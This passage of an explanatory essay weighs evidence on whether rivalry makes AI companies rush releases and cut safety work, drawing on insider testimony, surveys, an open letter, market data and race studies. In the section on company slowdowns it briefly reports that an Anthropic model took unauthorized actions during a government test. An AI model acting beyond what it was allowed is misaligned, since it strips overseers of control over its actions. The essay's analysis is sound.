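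A public complaint is weaker evidence because the people who complain select themselves, but it is stronger evidence if complaining was risky. Suppose that Halden, the invented company from earlier, has 1,000 employees, and that 300 of them believe rivals are forcing it to rush its releases if that is true, and 30 believe it if it is false. If complaining is easy and one in ten believers does it, somebody will almost certainly complain in either case, and the likelihood ratio of hearing at least one complaint is about 1.04. If complaining is so dangerous that only one in a thousand believers does it, the chance of hearing at least one complaint is 26% if the claim is true and 3% if it is false, for a ratio of about 9. Silence from such a company is only weak evidence against the claim, because usually nobody would speak even if it were true.

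How much a speaker risks depends on their position. Hubinger still had a job at Anthropic to lose when he agreed with Coxon. Coxon had given up his job, though he gained an enormous audience. The three from OpenAI had already lost their jobs and had reputations to defend. Even a large risk is evidence only that the speaker is sincere, since someone can sacrifice a fortune over a mistaken belief about why a launch date moved.

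Confidentiality agreements also make it hard to tell whether an insider who gives few details is barred from sharing them or has none. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the employees for offering few details.

### How to report a private conversation

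"People at the labs tell me they can't slow down" could describe one dinner or fifty interviews. Anyone who relies on private conversations can make them far more useful by including a few facts:

- **The speaker's role.** A head of testing knows how long tests took, and a finance chief knows what a delay would cost. If a job title would identify someone, "a manager who sets release dates" may be safe enough.
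- **The date** of the conversation, and when the listener wrote it down.
- **Whether the words are a quotation or a paraphrase.** "Can't", "won't" and "shouldn't" support different claims.
- **How many people were asked,** how the listener found them, how many declined to answer, and what the question was.
- **What nobody said,** including whether anyone had an opening to say it.

Naming the speaker, as Russell did with Hassabis, has the further advantage that the speaker can deny it. Where that isn't possible, a report might read like this invented one:

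Between March and May 2026, a researcher asked twelve managers at four frontier companies whether a rival's launch had ever changed the date of one of their own. She had met most of them at AI safety events. Nine answered. Five said yes, three said no and one was unsure. Two of the five described a particular release. Nobody mentioned a shortened safety test, but she didn't ask about one. The answers are paraphrased from notes she made the same day.

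This account is more useful to a reader than "everyone I talk to agrees", though it sounds less impressive. It is fair evidence that pressure from rivals changed at least two release dates, but it is no evidence either way about safety testing. It also includes the three managers who said no, whom a looser account would probably have left out.

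## What can surveys and open letters show?

A researcher who talks to nine managers she met at AI safety events can't tell how common their experience is. A survey can give a better estimate if it reaches a fair sample of the right people and asks about things they have seen. An open letter can include far more people than either, but its signers choose themselves, and they all endorse the same few sentences.

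### What 272 experts said about competition

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, including "competitive dynamics".

They recruited experts by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public form for volunteers, and approaching others through professional networks. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team could track responses only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 presumably came through the public form and the networks, where the response rate is unknown. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a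 survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do.

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered, and can then change their answers. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and could explain them. In October and November they saw charts of the group's ratings and the written comments, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

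Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of the 272 panelists said they knew about competitive dynamics. Only nine panelists said they worked at a frontier AI company, and the published results don't show how many of those nine were among the 68.

Each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that competitive dynamics might cause by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with the other two highest-rated risks (dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks). In that scenario, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. The interval accounts for chance variation among similar experts, but not for how they were selected.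 If companies and governments made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk, the chance fell to about 7%.

None of this directly tests any of the five claims. The experts read a definition in which AI developers or "state-like actors" compete in an AI "race", "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". They were therefore estimating the harm from a race whose existence and effect on safety were part of the definition. An expert who thought no such race existed could have put all 100 points on "negligible", so the high average suggests that few of the 68 dismiss the idea, but people who list competitive dynamics as a specialty were unlikely to dismiss it. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The definition also combines companies with countries, so an expert who feared only a race between the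 United States and China could give the same score as one who feared only a race between OpenAI and Google.

### What the experts saw and what they inferred

The experts' written comments reveal more about the basis for their opinions than the scores do. One expected competition to push firms into releasing models they knew to be harmful, because car and chemical companies had behaved that way. The analogy may well be good, but it could be made without observing an AI company. Another cited a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and considered competition a major factor in chatbots telling users what they want to hear. The teenager's father testified to the Senate about the conversations, but the link to competition was the expert's own inference.

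One expert wrote that, after reading the other comments, they came to think many severe scenarios could be traced back to competition and changed their scores. The Delphi method encourages such revisions, and they probably produce better-considered answers. But by November the experts were no longer independent sources, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been in the first.

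One dissenting expert thought companies could do "very easy things" to cool the race, such as setting up a jointly owned insurer through which they would police each other. This is compatible with the fifth claim, that no company can slow down alone, because the companies would be acting together. But it suggests that the race is much easier to escape than most talk of it implies. The drop from 16.6% to 7% also suggests this, though Saeri and colleagues caution that the risks with the highest scores had the most room to fall.

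The Delphi study also states that a developer who slows down to invest in safety "bears a direct competitive cost". Its survey didn't ask about this, and the works it cites for the claim are theoretical, so the claim rests on economic theory rather than on the survey's results.

### Has anyone asked the staff?

Employees of frontier companies could report what they have seen, but no published survey appears to have asked them directly whether they are under pressure to move fast.

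The closest thing to a survey of AI company employees about competitive pressure is one that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, developed with Coventry University. It is open to all employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies handle concerns. The listed topics don't include competition, though an employee might mention a rushed launch. AIWI plans to publish a report.

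Other surveys have asked different people or different questions:

- Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes 34 questions for the companies themselves, on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. A company's official answer is another disclosure, with the problems that disclosures have.
- AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 5%, according to Fortune. That is a forecast about the technology, and says nothing about anyone's deadlines.
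- xAI's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, mentions surveying employees, but about their projections of future AI capabilities.

It seems possible to reach staff at AI companies. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of inequality in the AI community, had 67 respondents from Google DeepMind. The companies could also ask their own employees about pressure, and may have done so privately.

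### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"?

The largest collection of staff opinion is the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026. A copy of the list posted on the code-sharing site GitHub on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the figures in his newsletter, thezvi:

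| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google (including DeepMind) | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough. In the Google row, the denominator also appears to be the staff of Google DeepMind alone, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business, so the true share for DeepMind is probably lower. Even if all 1,324 later signers had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only about 5% of the staff.

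A 5% turnout is impressive for a letter of this kind, especially since the signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but it is weak evidence of what the other 95% think. Some of them surely disagreed, but others may have been away, disliked signing letters, or feared their manager's reaction.

### Why a signature doesn't report what happened at work

Most of the letter is a forecast about automated AI research and a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. One sentence concerns competition and describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

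No signer could have observed this about every company and country. Signers also couldn't strike out the sentence if they agreed with the request but doubted the claim. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, admired that it was drafted so people could sign without committing to a particular view of the risks. This was sensible if the aim was to collect signatures, but it makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believed.

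The signers' reasons varied widely in the 70 public comments on the list. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing of AI could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, considered coordination between American labs feasible and was much more worried about China. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of the work each month and had "significantly increased our rate of progress". If that is why Anthropic has sped up, it might have done so even without rivals.

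A few comments come closer to supporting the fourth claim, that competition reduces safety effort. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote of seeing how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton of Google felt that competition was constraining "all the AI labs" to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Both comments deserve some weight, but neither identifies a test that a lab shortened, and Wolverton is very unlikely to have inside knowledge of all the labs. The employees who complained about confidentiality agreements in 2024 were at least describing their own situation, though Platformer found few details in their letter.

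Signing was also fairly safe at some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Employees there who signed were agreeing with their employer's public position. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs' talk of "doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist signed.

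Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of employees who have seen a safety test cut short because of a rival's launch would sign such a letter, against 4% of those who haven't. A signature would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 for the claim that the signer has seen this happen. Multiplying that ratio across a thousand signatures would overstate the evidence, because the signers were responding to the same text, the same news and often the same colleagues. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Jan Leike and Jasmine Wang signed and also made individual statements, so treating the two as separate evidence risks double counting.

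The letter is better evidence for the second claim, that the people who run the companies feel pressure, because some of those people signed it. But even for that claim, it adds little to what Amodei has written at length under his own name.

### A survey that could find out

A better survey would start with a list of employees, sorted by role. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included a recruiter, a network engineer and someone who sells to the public sector, who probably don't know why a safety test ended early. Those who set release dates, run the tests, train the models or manage the budgets are most likely to know. The survey would draw a random sample from each of these groups and report their answers separately. Researchers would probably need the companies' help to get a complete list, but the companies should have no control over the questions or the results.

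The response rate matters a great deal. If a fraction $r$ of the sample responds, and a fraction $p$ of those who respond say yes, the true share of the sample who would say yes lies somewhere in this range:

$$rp \;\leq\; \text{true share} \;\leq\; rp + (1 - r)$$

If 20% of the people sampled respond to a survey and 70% of them say yes, the share of the full sample who would say yes could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. With an 80% response rate, it would be between 56% and 76%. These ranges are worst cases, which assume that the nonrespondents would all have said no or all have said yes, but they show why 300 answers from a sample of 375 are better evidence than answers from 1,000 volunteers.

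The questions should be about particular decisions in the last six months, and should not mention a race. For example:

1. Which decisions about the timing of a training run, safety test or release did you take part in or see firsthand?
2. Did the planned date or length change? By how many days, and in which direction?
3. What reasons did people give at the time?
4. Did anyone ask for more time for safety work, and what happened?
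5. Did your company extend a test or delay a release for safety when it expected a rival to launch soon?

Respondents should answer the third question in their own words before they see a list of possible reasons. The list should include rivals' plans, customer demand, technical faults, test results and chip shortages, in random order. The fifth question lets respondents report evidence against the claim that competition reduces safety effort. The researchers should also say in advance what result would weaken that claim. For instance, if respondents describe 40 changes to safety tests, and rivals were a reason for only two of them, that would count against the claim for those six months.

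Analysts would have to count decisions as well as people. If fifty employees of Halden, the invented company from earlier, all describe the same shortened test, their accounts are strong evidence of one event. A headline that "fifty employees report cuts to safety testing" would make it sound as if the company regularly shortened its tests.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* illustrates how surveys can go wrong. METR criticized the sample size, question granularity and framing of a survey on model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report. It also pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Asking about dates and days would help, because people can check those against a calendar.

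A job title can identify a respondent even after names are removed. AIWI makes every question optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, which protects respondents but makes companies harder to compare. Researchers could instead send each person in the sample a single-use link, store the list of links separately from the answers, and publish results only for groups of at least ten people.

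For the most sensitive question, respondents could also flip a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody else can tell whether a particular yes was prompted by the coin. If 60% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% came from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20%. The drawback is a larger margin of error. With 400 respondents, it would be about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

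### What a perfect survey would still leave open

If everyone in the sample responded, remembered accurately and told the truth, the survey could establish the second claim, since decision-makers know whether they feel pressure. It could also provide strong evidence for the fourth by showing how often managers cut safety work and gave a rival as the reason. It would be less conclusive about competition's overall effect on safety effort, because competition might also have led a company to hire more safety staff years earlier.

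It could not establish the first claim, that moving first benefits a company. Whether it does depends on customers, investors and how quickly rivals can copy a product, and most employees don't have special knowledge of these things.

It also could not establish the third claim, that companies move faster than they would without close rivals. Employees can say how fast they believe their company would move without those rivals, but people are bad at this kind of comparison even when it concerns their own work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Judging how fast a whole company would have moved in a different market is much harder.

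For a similar reason, surveys and open letters can't establish the fifth claim, that no company can slow down alone. A survey could show that nearly every manager believes it, and that belief might be enough to keep them all from slowing down. But whether the claim is true depends on whether customers would leave and rivals would use the time to pull ahead if a company did slow down.

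## Does the companies' conduct show that rivals set the pace?

The third of the five claims is that rivals make AI companies faster. A company's actions are in some ways better evidence about this than its staff's statements, because the company gives something up when it spends billions or delays a training run. But companies can do the same thing for several reasons, and rivalry is only one of them.

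### Investment

When Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Stuart Russell testify about AI companies' incentives, she pointed to the private investment his report cited. Spending on AI has kept growing since. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their forecasts for the whole year, in billions of dollars, changed like this:

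| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Much of this money goes to data centers for AI, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over the next five years.

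Like the investment in Russell's report, this spending is better evidence that companies expect AI to be profitable than that they are racing. Even a company with no rivals would build data centers if customers wanted them, and customers do. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong cloud growth at both companies, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, calls demand for AI "hot" and spending on it "monstrous". Three of the four companies also rent computing power to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so they can fill their data centers with customers without having to beat rivals.

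Mills argues that frontier companies will have to profit from the investment, "which means outpacing competitors". But the size of the investment doesn't show that they must outpace competitors, since several companies could profit at once.

Mills also says investors will press OpenAI and Anthropic for ever better models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations, but investors would want the same from a monopoly.

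Rivalry would be easier to see if one company changed its spending because another had. Between January and July, Amazon raised its spending forecast by 10%, and the midpoints of Google's and Meta's forecasts rose by 11% and 10%. The three companies may have been matching one another, but they would have made the same changes if equipment had become 10% more expensive, or if their customers had all wanted 10% more computing power. Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's cut in October to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. When supply limits a company's spending, that spending is a poor measure of how badly the company wants to win.

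### How quickly a model loses its customers

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company and can switch between them by changing one line of code. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed OpenRouter's weekly sales from 437 archived copies of its web pages and, for the last 22 weeks, its official data feed. Their main dataset covers 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They call a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of available versions when it went on sale.

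The typical frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals accounted for roughly four fifths of the loss. The developer's own newer models accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on the method, and price cuts for almost none. Developers therefore have to earn revenue from a new model quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version would need revenue at an annual rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to cover the cost of training it.

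This is strong evidence that a company loses a lot by standing still, which is most of what is needed to support the first claim. It also fits Arbel and Tokson's view that leads in AI don't last, since a company can't rely for long on a lead that halves in twelve weeks.

The result applies best to customers who can easily leave. OpenRouter's figures leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI companies' own consumer products, such as the ChatGPT app. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming but didn't fall at all in translation. Revenue also fell much less than share, because the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had shortly after launch. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the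 fall would have been 67% to 78%.

A company that loses customers this fast might not respond by hurrying, even though it has a reason to. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that when a rival improves its model, a given improvement in the company's own model becomes worth less, because the company has fewer customers to earn money from. By itself, that effect would weaken the incentive to invest.

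### One week after a rival

The same study has some of the most direct evidence on timing. Anthropic led the marketplace by revenue in 106 of 116 weeks. Eight of the 30 frontier versions that went on sale in that period were Anthropic's, and its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Anthropic keeps its position partly by responding to rivals.

A week is far too short to train a model, so if Anthropic was responding, it was choosing when to launch a model it had nearly finished. It may even have finished some of these models earlier and held them until a rival's launch prompted it to release them. Rivalry would then have changed the announcement dates but not the pace of research.

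Some releases will also fall close together by luck. Suppose that rivals' releases have nothing to do with Anthropic's, and arrive at random at an average rate of $r$ per week. On the day of an Anthropic release, the probability that more than $t$ weeks have passed since the last rival release is

$$P(\text{gap} > t) = e^{-rt}$$

so the median gap is $\ln 2 / r$. Rivals released 22 frontier versions in 116 weeks, which makes $r$ about 0.19 and the median gap 3.7 weeks. The actual gap of one week is much shorter.

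But eight releases is a small sample. The sales data are weekly, so a gap of a week or less roughly means that a rival released a model in the same week or the week before, which would happen by chance 32% of the time. The median of the eight gaps will be this short if at least five of them are, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 7%. If releases in the same week don't count, the probability is below 1%.

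These figures depend heavily on which models are counted. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues count 62 frontier versions from nearly the same period, which suggests a looser definition. If rivals made the same proportion of those, $r$ would be about 0.39 and the median gap expected by luck would be 1.8 weeks. The probability of getting a median of a week or less by luck would be 46%, so the one-week gap would be almost no evidence that rivals set the pace.

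Releases also bunch together more than they would by chance. New versions in the most capable quarter of the market averaged 0.54 per week. If they arrived at random at that rate, 42% of weeks would have at least one, but only 24% did. Some of the bunching is probably one company launching several sizes of a model at once, which means there are fewer separate launches and a one-week gap is less likely to occur by chance. But if several companies tend to launch in the same week, short gaps are likely even when no company is responding to another.

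### Shared causes

Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, and a rival both order the same new chip. The supplier ships it four months late, so both companies finish training four months late and launch within a week of each other. Anyone who looked only at the dates would think one company had launched in response to the other.

Demand can have the same effect. Programming accounts for half of the use that OpenRouter classifies, so the companies selling there want many of the same customers. They may well finish their coding models at about the same time as a result. Weekly use of the marketplace grew from 12 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, and even a company with no rivals would have hurried to serve a market growing that fast.

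A company can also speed up its rivals by showing that a training method works, since they can start using it within weeks. They move faster because they have learned something, which is different from being afraid to wait.

These explanations lead to different predictions, so better data could separate them:

- **Luck.** The time since the last rival release should be about as long as the time until the next one. If Anthropic is responding to rivals, the first should be shorter, unless rivals respond to Anthropic just as quickly.
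- **Chip supply.** Companies that depend on the same supplier should move together. Google designs many of its own chips, so it should often be out of step.
- **Demand.** Companies should also speed up in fast-growing uses where they have no close rival.

Comparing periods with and without a rival release is a poor way to measure competitive pressure, because the periods without one are rare and mostly involve models far from the frontier. The data include only 310 four-week periods with no comparable rival release nearby, against more than 9,000 cases of a model facing a new rival. A model's share of revenue fell by 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by 21% in the periods without one. These similar declines don't show that rival releases hardly matter, since rivals took most of the lost share. Researchers also have almost no weeks in which to observe a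 frontier company without competitive pressure.

### How economists have tested for races elsewhere

Economists had to separate racing from shared causes long before the question came up for AI companies. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used the internal records of ten large drug companies to compare their spending on individual research programs. In a race, a company should react when a rival spends more on the same kind of drug, either by matching the increase or by giving up.

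Cockburn and Henderson found little sign that rivals set the pace, although people had often described the industry as a patent race. Companies often moved into the same areas, but mostly because the science had opened up an opportunity that all of them could see. After allowing for such opportunities, one company's investment was only weakly related to another's. Companies also tended to have more success when their rivals did, which suggests that they were learning from one another.

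Josh Lerner found more support for racing in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997). He studied makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988 and measured their progress by storage density. Theories of racing differ on whether the leader or a follower should try harder. Lerner found that companies somewhat behind the leader were the most likely to improve their drives, as expected if they were racing to catch up. His design needs only public information about products, so it is easier to copy than Cockburn and Henderson's.

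Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 occasions when an AI developer's own release improved its position relative to the five leading developers, and their data contain a similar pattern. The advantage shrank by about a third in six months and by about 60% in a year. Followers may have been trying harder, but it is also easier to copy a discovery than to make one, and an unusually good release is likely to be followed by more ordinary ones. Lerner's test is more convincing where researchers can rule out those other explanations.

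In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested something closer to the fourth claim, that competition reduces safety effort. They studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The database also records how well each structure fits the experimental data, which gave Hill and Stein an objective measure of quality.

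Hill and Stein estimated how important each project looked before anyone had finished it. The most promising projects attracted more competing teams, and those teams finished faster and produced worse structures. But important proteins might just be harder to work on, which would lower quality without any race. So Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, and found a weaker pattern. This comparison is the best part of the study, because difficulty should affect both groups, while the fear of coming second should mostly affect scientists with more reason to publish first.

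### The same approach on Hugging Face

*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) adapts Hill and Stein's approach to AI models on Hugging Face, where people often build on one another's work. It covers the most downloaded base models released in each month of 2024 and the models others built from them within a year. After removing likely spam, the researchers had 66,935 derived models, built from 805 base models.

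Liu and colleagues measured a model's quality by the number of "likes" it had received, and competition by how many models built on the same original came out in the same week. They estimated that releasing a model 90 days later was associated with about 9% fewer likes, and a doubling of competition with about 4% fewer. The first pattern appeared in 11 of the 12 months and the second in 10.

Neither of the study's results shows that competition made anyone faster, although its title suggests a race. Hill and Stein treated speed as something that competition might change. Liu and colleagues instead used the time before release to explain how many likes a model got. They could at most find a reward for being early, which is evidence about incentives.

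Even that evidence is doubtful. They counted all the likes a model had accumulated by 3 February 2026 and compared models whose originals came out in the same month, so a later release nearly always meant less time to collect likes. For an original released in December 2024, a model built from it and released a month later had about a year to collect likes, while one released eleven months later had about two or three months. They adjusted for downloads, which also build up over time, and that may remove part of the problem.

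Liu and colleagues acknowledge that likes are not technical benchmarks or safety tests. A model can also get fewer likes in a crowded week just because people have more to look at. The study has no comparison group like Hill and Stein's less hurried scientists. It is evidence about attention on Hugging Face, where many contributors are hobbyists, but almost no evidence about whether competition from Google makes OpenAI train models faster.

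Researchers could copy Hill and Stein's design better by comparing projects inside frontier companies. Zhang and colleagues found that models lose their value much faster in programming than in translation. If rivals set the pace, companies should hurry their programming tools more than their translation tools, and perhaps test the programming tools less thoroughly. Researchers would need internal schedules to check this, and would have to allow for the larger market for programming.

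### When companies slow down

Some recent conduct suggests that rivals do not set the pace. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Axios reported that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause. Anthropic then revealed a pause of several weeks, after two incidents that included unauthorized actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government test.

These pauses are weak evidence against the third claim, because a company under pressure from rivals would still stop for a serious enough accident. They also came close together, which may reflect shared causes. Both companies had just had an alarming incident, and *Pacing the Frontier* had just come out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Shared causes can lead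 companies to slow down together or speed up together, so neither pattern proves whether they are racing.

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This decision is more informative because no incident forced it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and other reports rely on Dario Amodei's announcement, so they don't independently confirm the delay.

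*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that included alignment. Some of them came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay suspected that it was "safety-washing", because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. That is possible, but reinforcement learning is a large part of those stages, so a company that was just moving on to them would probably have wanted those staff to stay.

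Zhang and colleagues' estimates give a rough upper limit on the market share Anthropic would lose if the delay means its next model reaches customers six weeks later than planned. They estimate that a leading developer that stopped releasing models altogether would lose about 21% of its market share in six weeks, at least among customers who switch easily. Anthropic's loss should be smaller because its current models remain on sale and the company can keep improving them. Amodei also presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wants Congress to adopt, and a delay that helps him make that case has some value to Anthropic, which partly offsets the loss.

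The effect on AI progress looks smaller still. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and found that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment, in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. If that continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

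Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their estimate rests on the same assumptions, and an error in the model would affect both results.

If the delay was about two or three days, even a company whose pace depended almost entirely on its rivals could have accepted it, so the delay hardly counts against the claim that rivals make companies move faster.

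Anthropic's slowdown could even support the claim that rivals set the pace. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its own safety problems, and that Chinese companies were falling behind because they found it harder to train their models on American ones. If Anthropic slowed down because it had less to fear from its rivals, then its rivals had been setting its pace. A delay would count most against the claim if the company's closest rivals were speeding up at the time.

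### Testing a company's response to a surprise

The best way to test the third claim on its own would be to compare a company's schedule before and after a rival unexpectedly released a model. A surprise release helps because it isn't caused by the chip shortages, customers and published research that affect every company. If Halden moves a launch to an earlier date soon after such a release, and nothing else has changed, the rival is probably the reason.

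Researchers would need Halden's planned dates from before the surprise, since the public usually sees only the final one. They would also need a comparison company that uses the same chips and faces similar demand but doesn't compete with the surprising product. The estimate is then a subtraction:

$$\text{effect of the rival} = \text{days Halden moved forward} - \text{days the comparison company moved forward}$$

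Suppose Halden plans to release a model on 1 June. A rival surprises it on 10 April, and Halden launches on 18 May, 14 days early. If the comparison company also launches 4 days early because its chips arrived ahead of time, the rival sped up Halden's launch by about 10 days. One case could easily be a fluke, so researchers would want a dozen or more.

They should also follow the company for longer than one launch. If Halden's next two models arrive when it had always planned, the surprise moved one launch date but had no lasting effect on the pace. If they also come early, Halden did speed up. The planned length of each safety test would be worth recording too, because a company can launch 10 days early by working weekends or by cutting 10 days of testing. Journalists reporting on shortened testing at OpenAI have rarely been able to tell which of the two happened.

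DeepSeek's release of cheap and capable models in January 2025 is an obvious test of whether rivals set the pace. Rivals did not respond by cutting prices, at least on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that prices there changed at an annual rate of 1.1 times per model in the eight weeks after the release, compared with 3.7 at other times. DeepSeek did prompt one of OpenAI's code reds, though that may not have made the company faster overall.

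Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's release to measure how much buyers care about price, and at first the result looked strong. But when they repeated the calculation for all 26 eight-week periods they could construct, the result looked about as strong in every one, with the DeepSeek period in the middle, so they had measured something that was always true of the market. A study of schedules should run the same check by picking ordinary weeks at random and seeing whether companies appear to "respond" to those as well.

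A lack of response would not refute the third claim, because pressure from rivals might already have Halden working as fast as it can. It would therefore help to study cases where a rival unexpectedly falls behind, since a company that had been working at full speed out of fear could then slow down.

Anthropic's delay may be such a case. OpenAI and Google presumably had launch dates and testing schedules in place before Amodei announced it on 30 November 2026. If rivals set the pace for these two companies, some of those dates should slip in the following months, or some of the tests should get longer. This comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI and Google may have expected the delay, and the political pressure to slow down affects all three companies. But someone with access to the schedules could record the planned dates now and compare them with what happens.

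## What do formal models and experiments add?

Outsiders rarely see the dates a company originally planned, so some researchers study racing without them. They either build formal models, using mathematical assumptions about companies to work out what those companies would do, or pay people to play a game that resembles a race.

### A game with two companies

Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, has one rival, and that each company either moves fast or holds back. The table shows Halden's payoff, which could be profit in billions of dollars. The rival's payoffs follow the same pattern. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used these numbers to describe a race between countries.

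| | Rival holds back | Rival moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| Halden holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Halden moves fast | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, Halden gets 4 by moving fast and 3 by holding back. If the rival moves fast, Halden gets 2 by moving fast and nothing by holding back. Moving fast is better whatever the rival does, so economists call it a dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both companies move fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

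Now change the 4 to a 2, perhaps because hospitals refuse to buy a model that Halden has hardly tested when a safer one is on its way. If Halden expects the rival to hold back, it should hold back too, since 3 is better than 2. If it expects the rival to move fast, it should still move fast. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival holds back. Halden then gets $3p$ on average by holding back and 2 by moving fast, so it should hold back when

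$$3p > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

With the original payoffs, Halden would move fast even if it were certain the rival would hold back, so a promise from the rival would be useless and only an enforceable rule would help. If the payoff of 4 were 2 instead, a believable promise might be enough.

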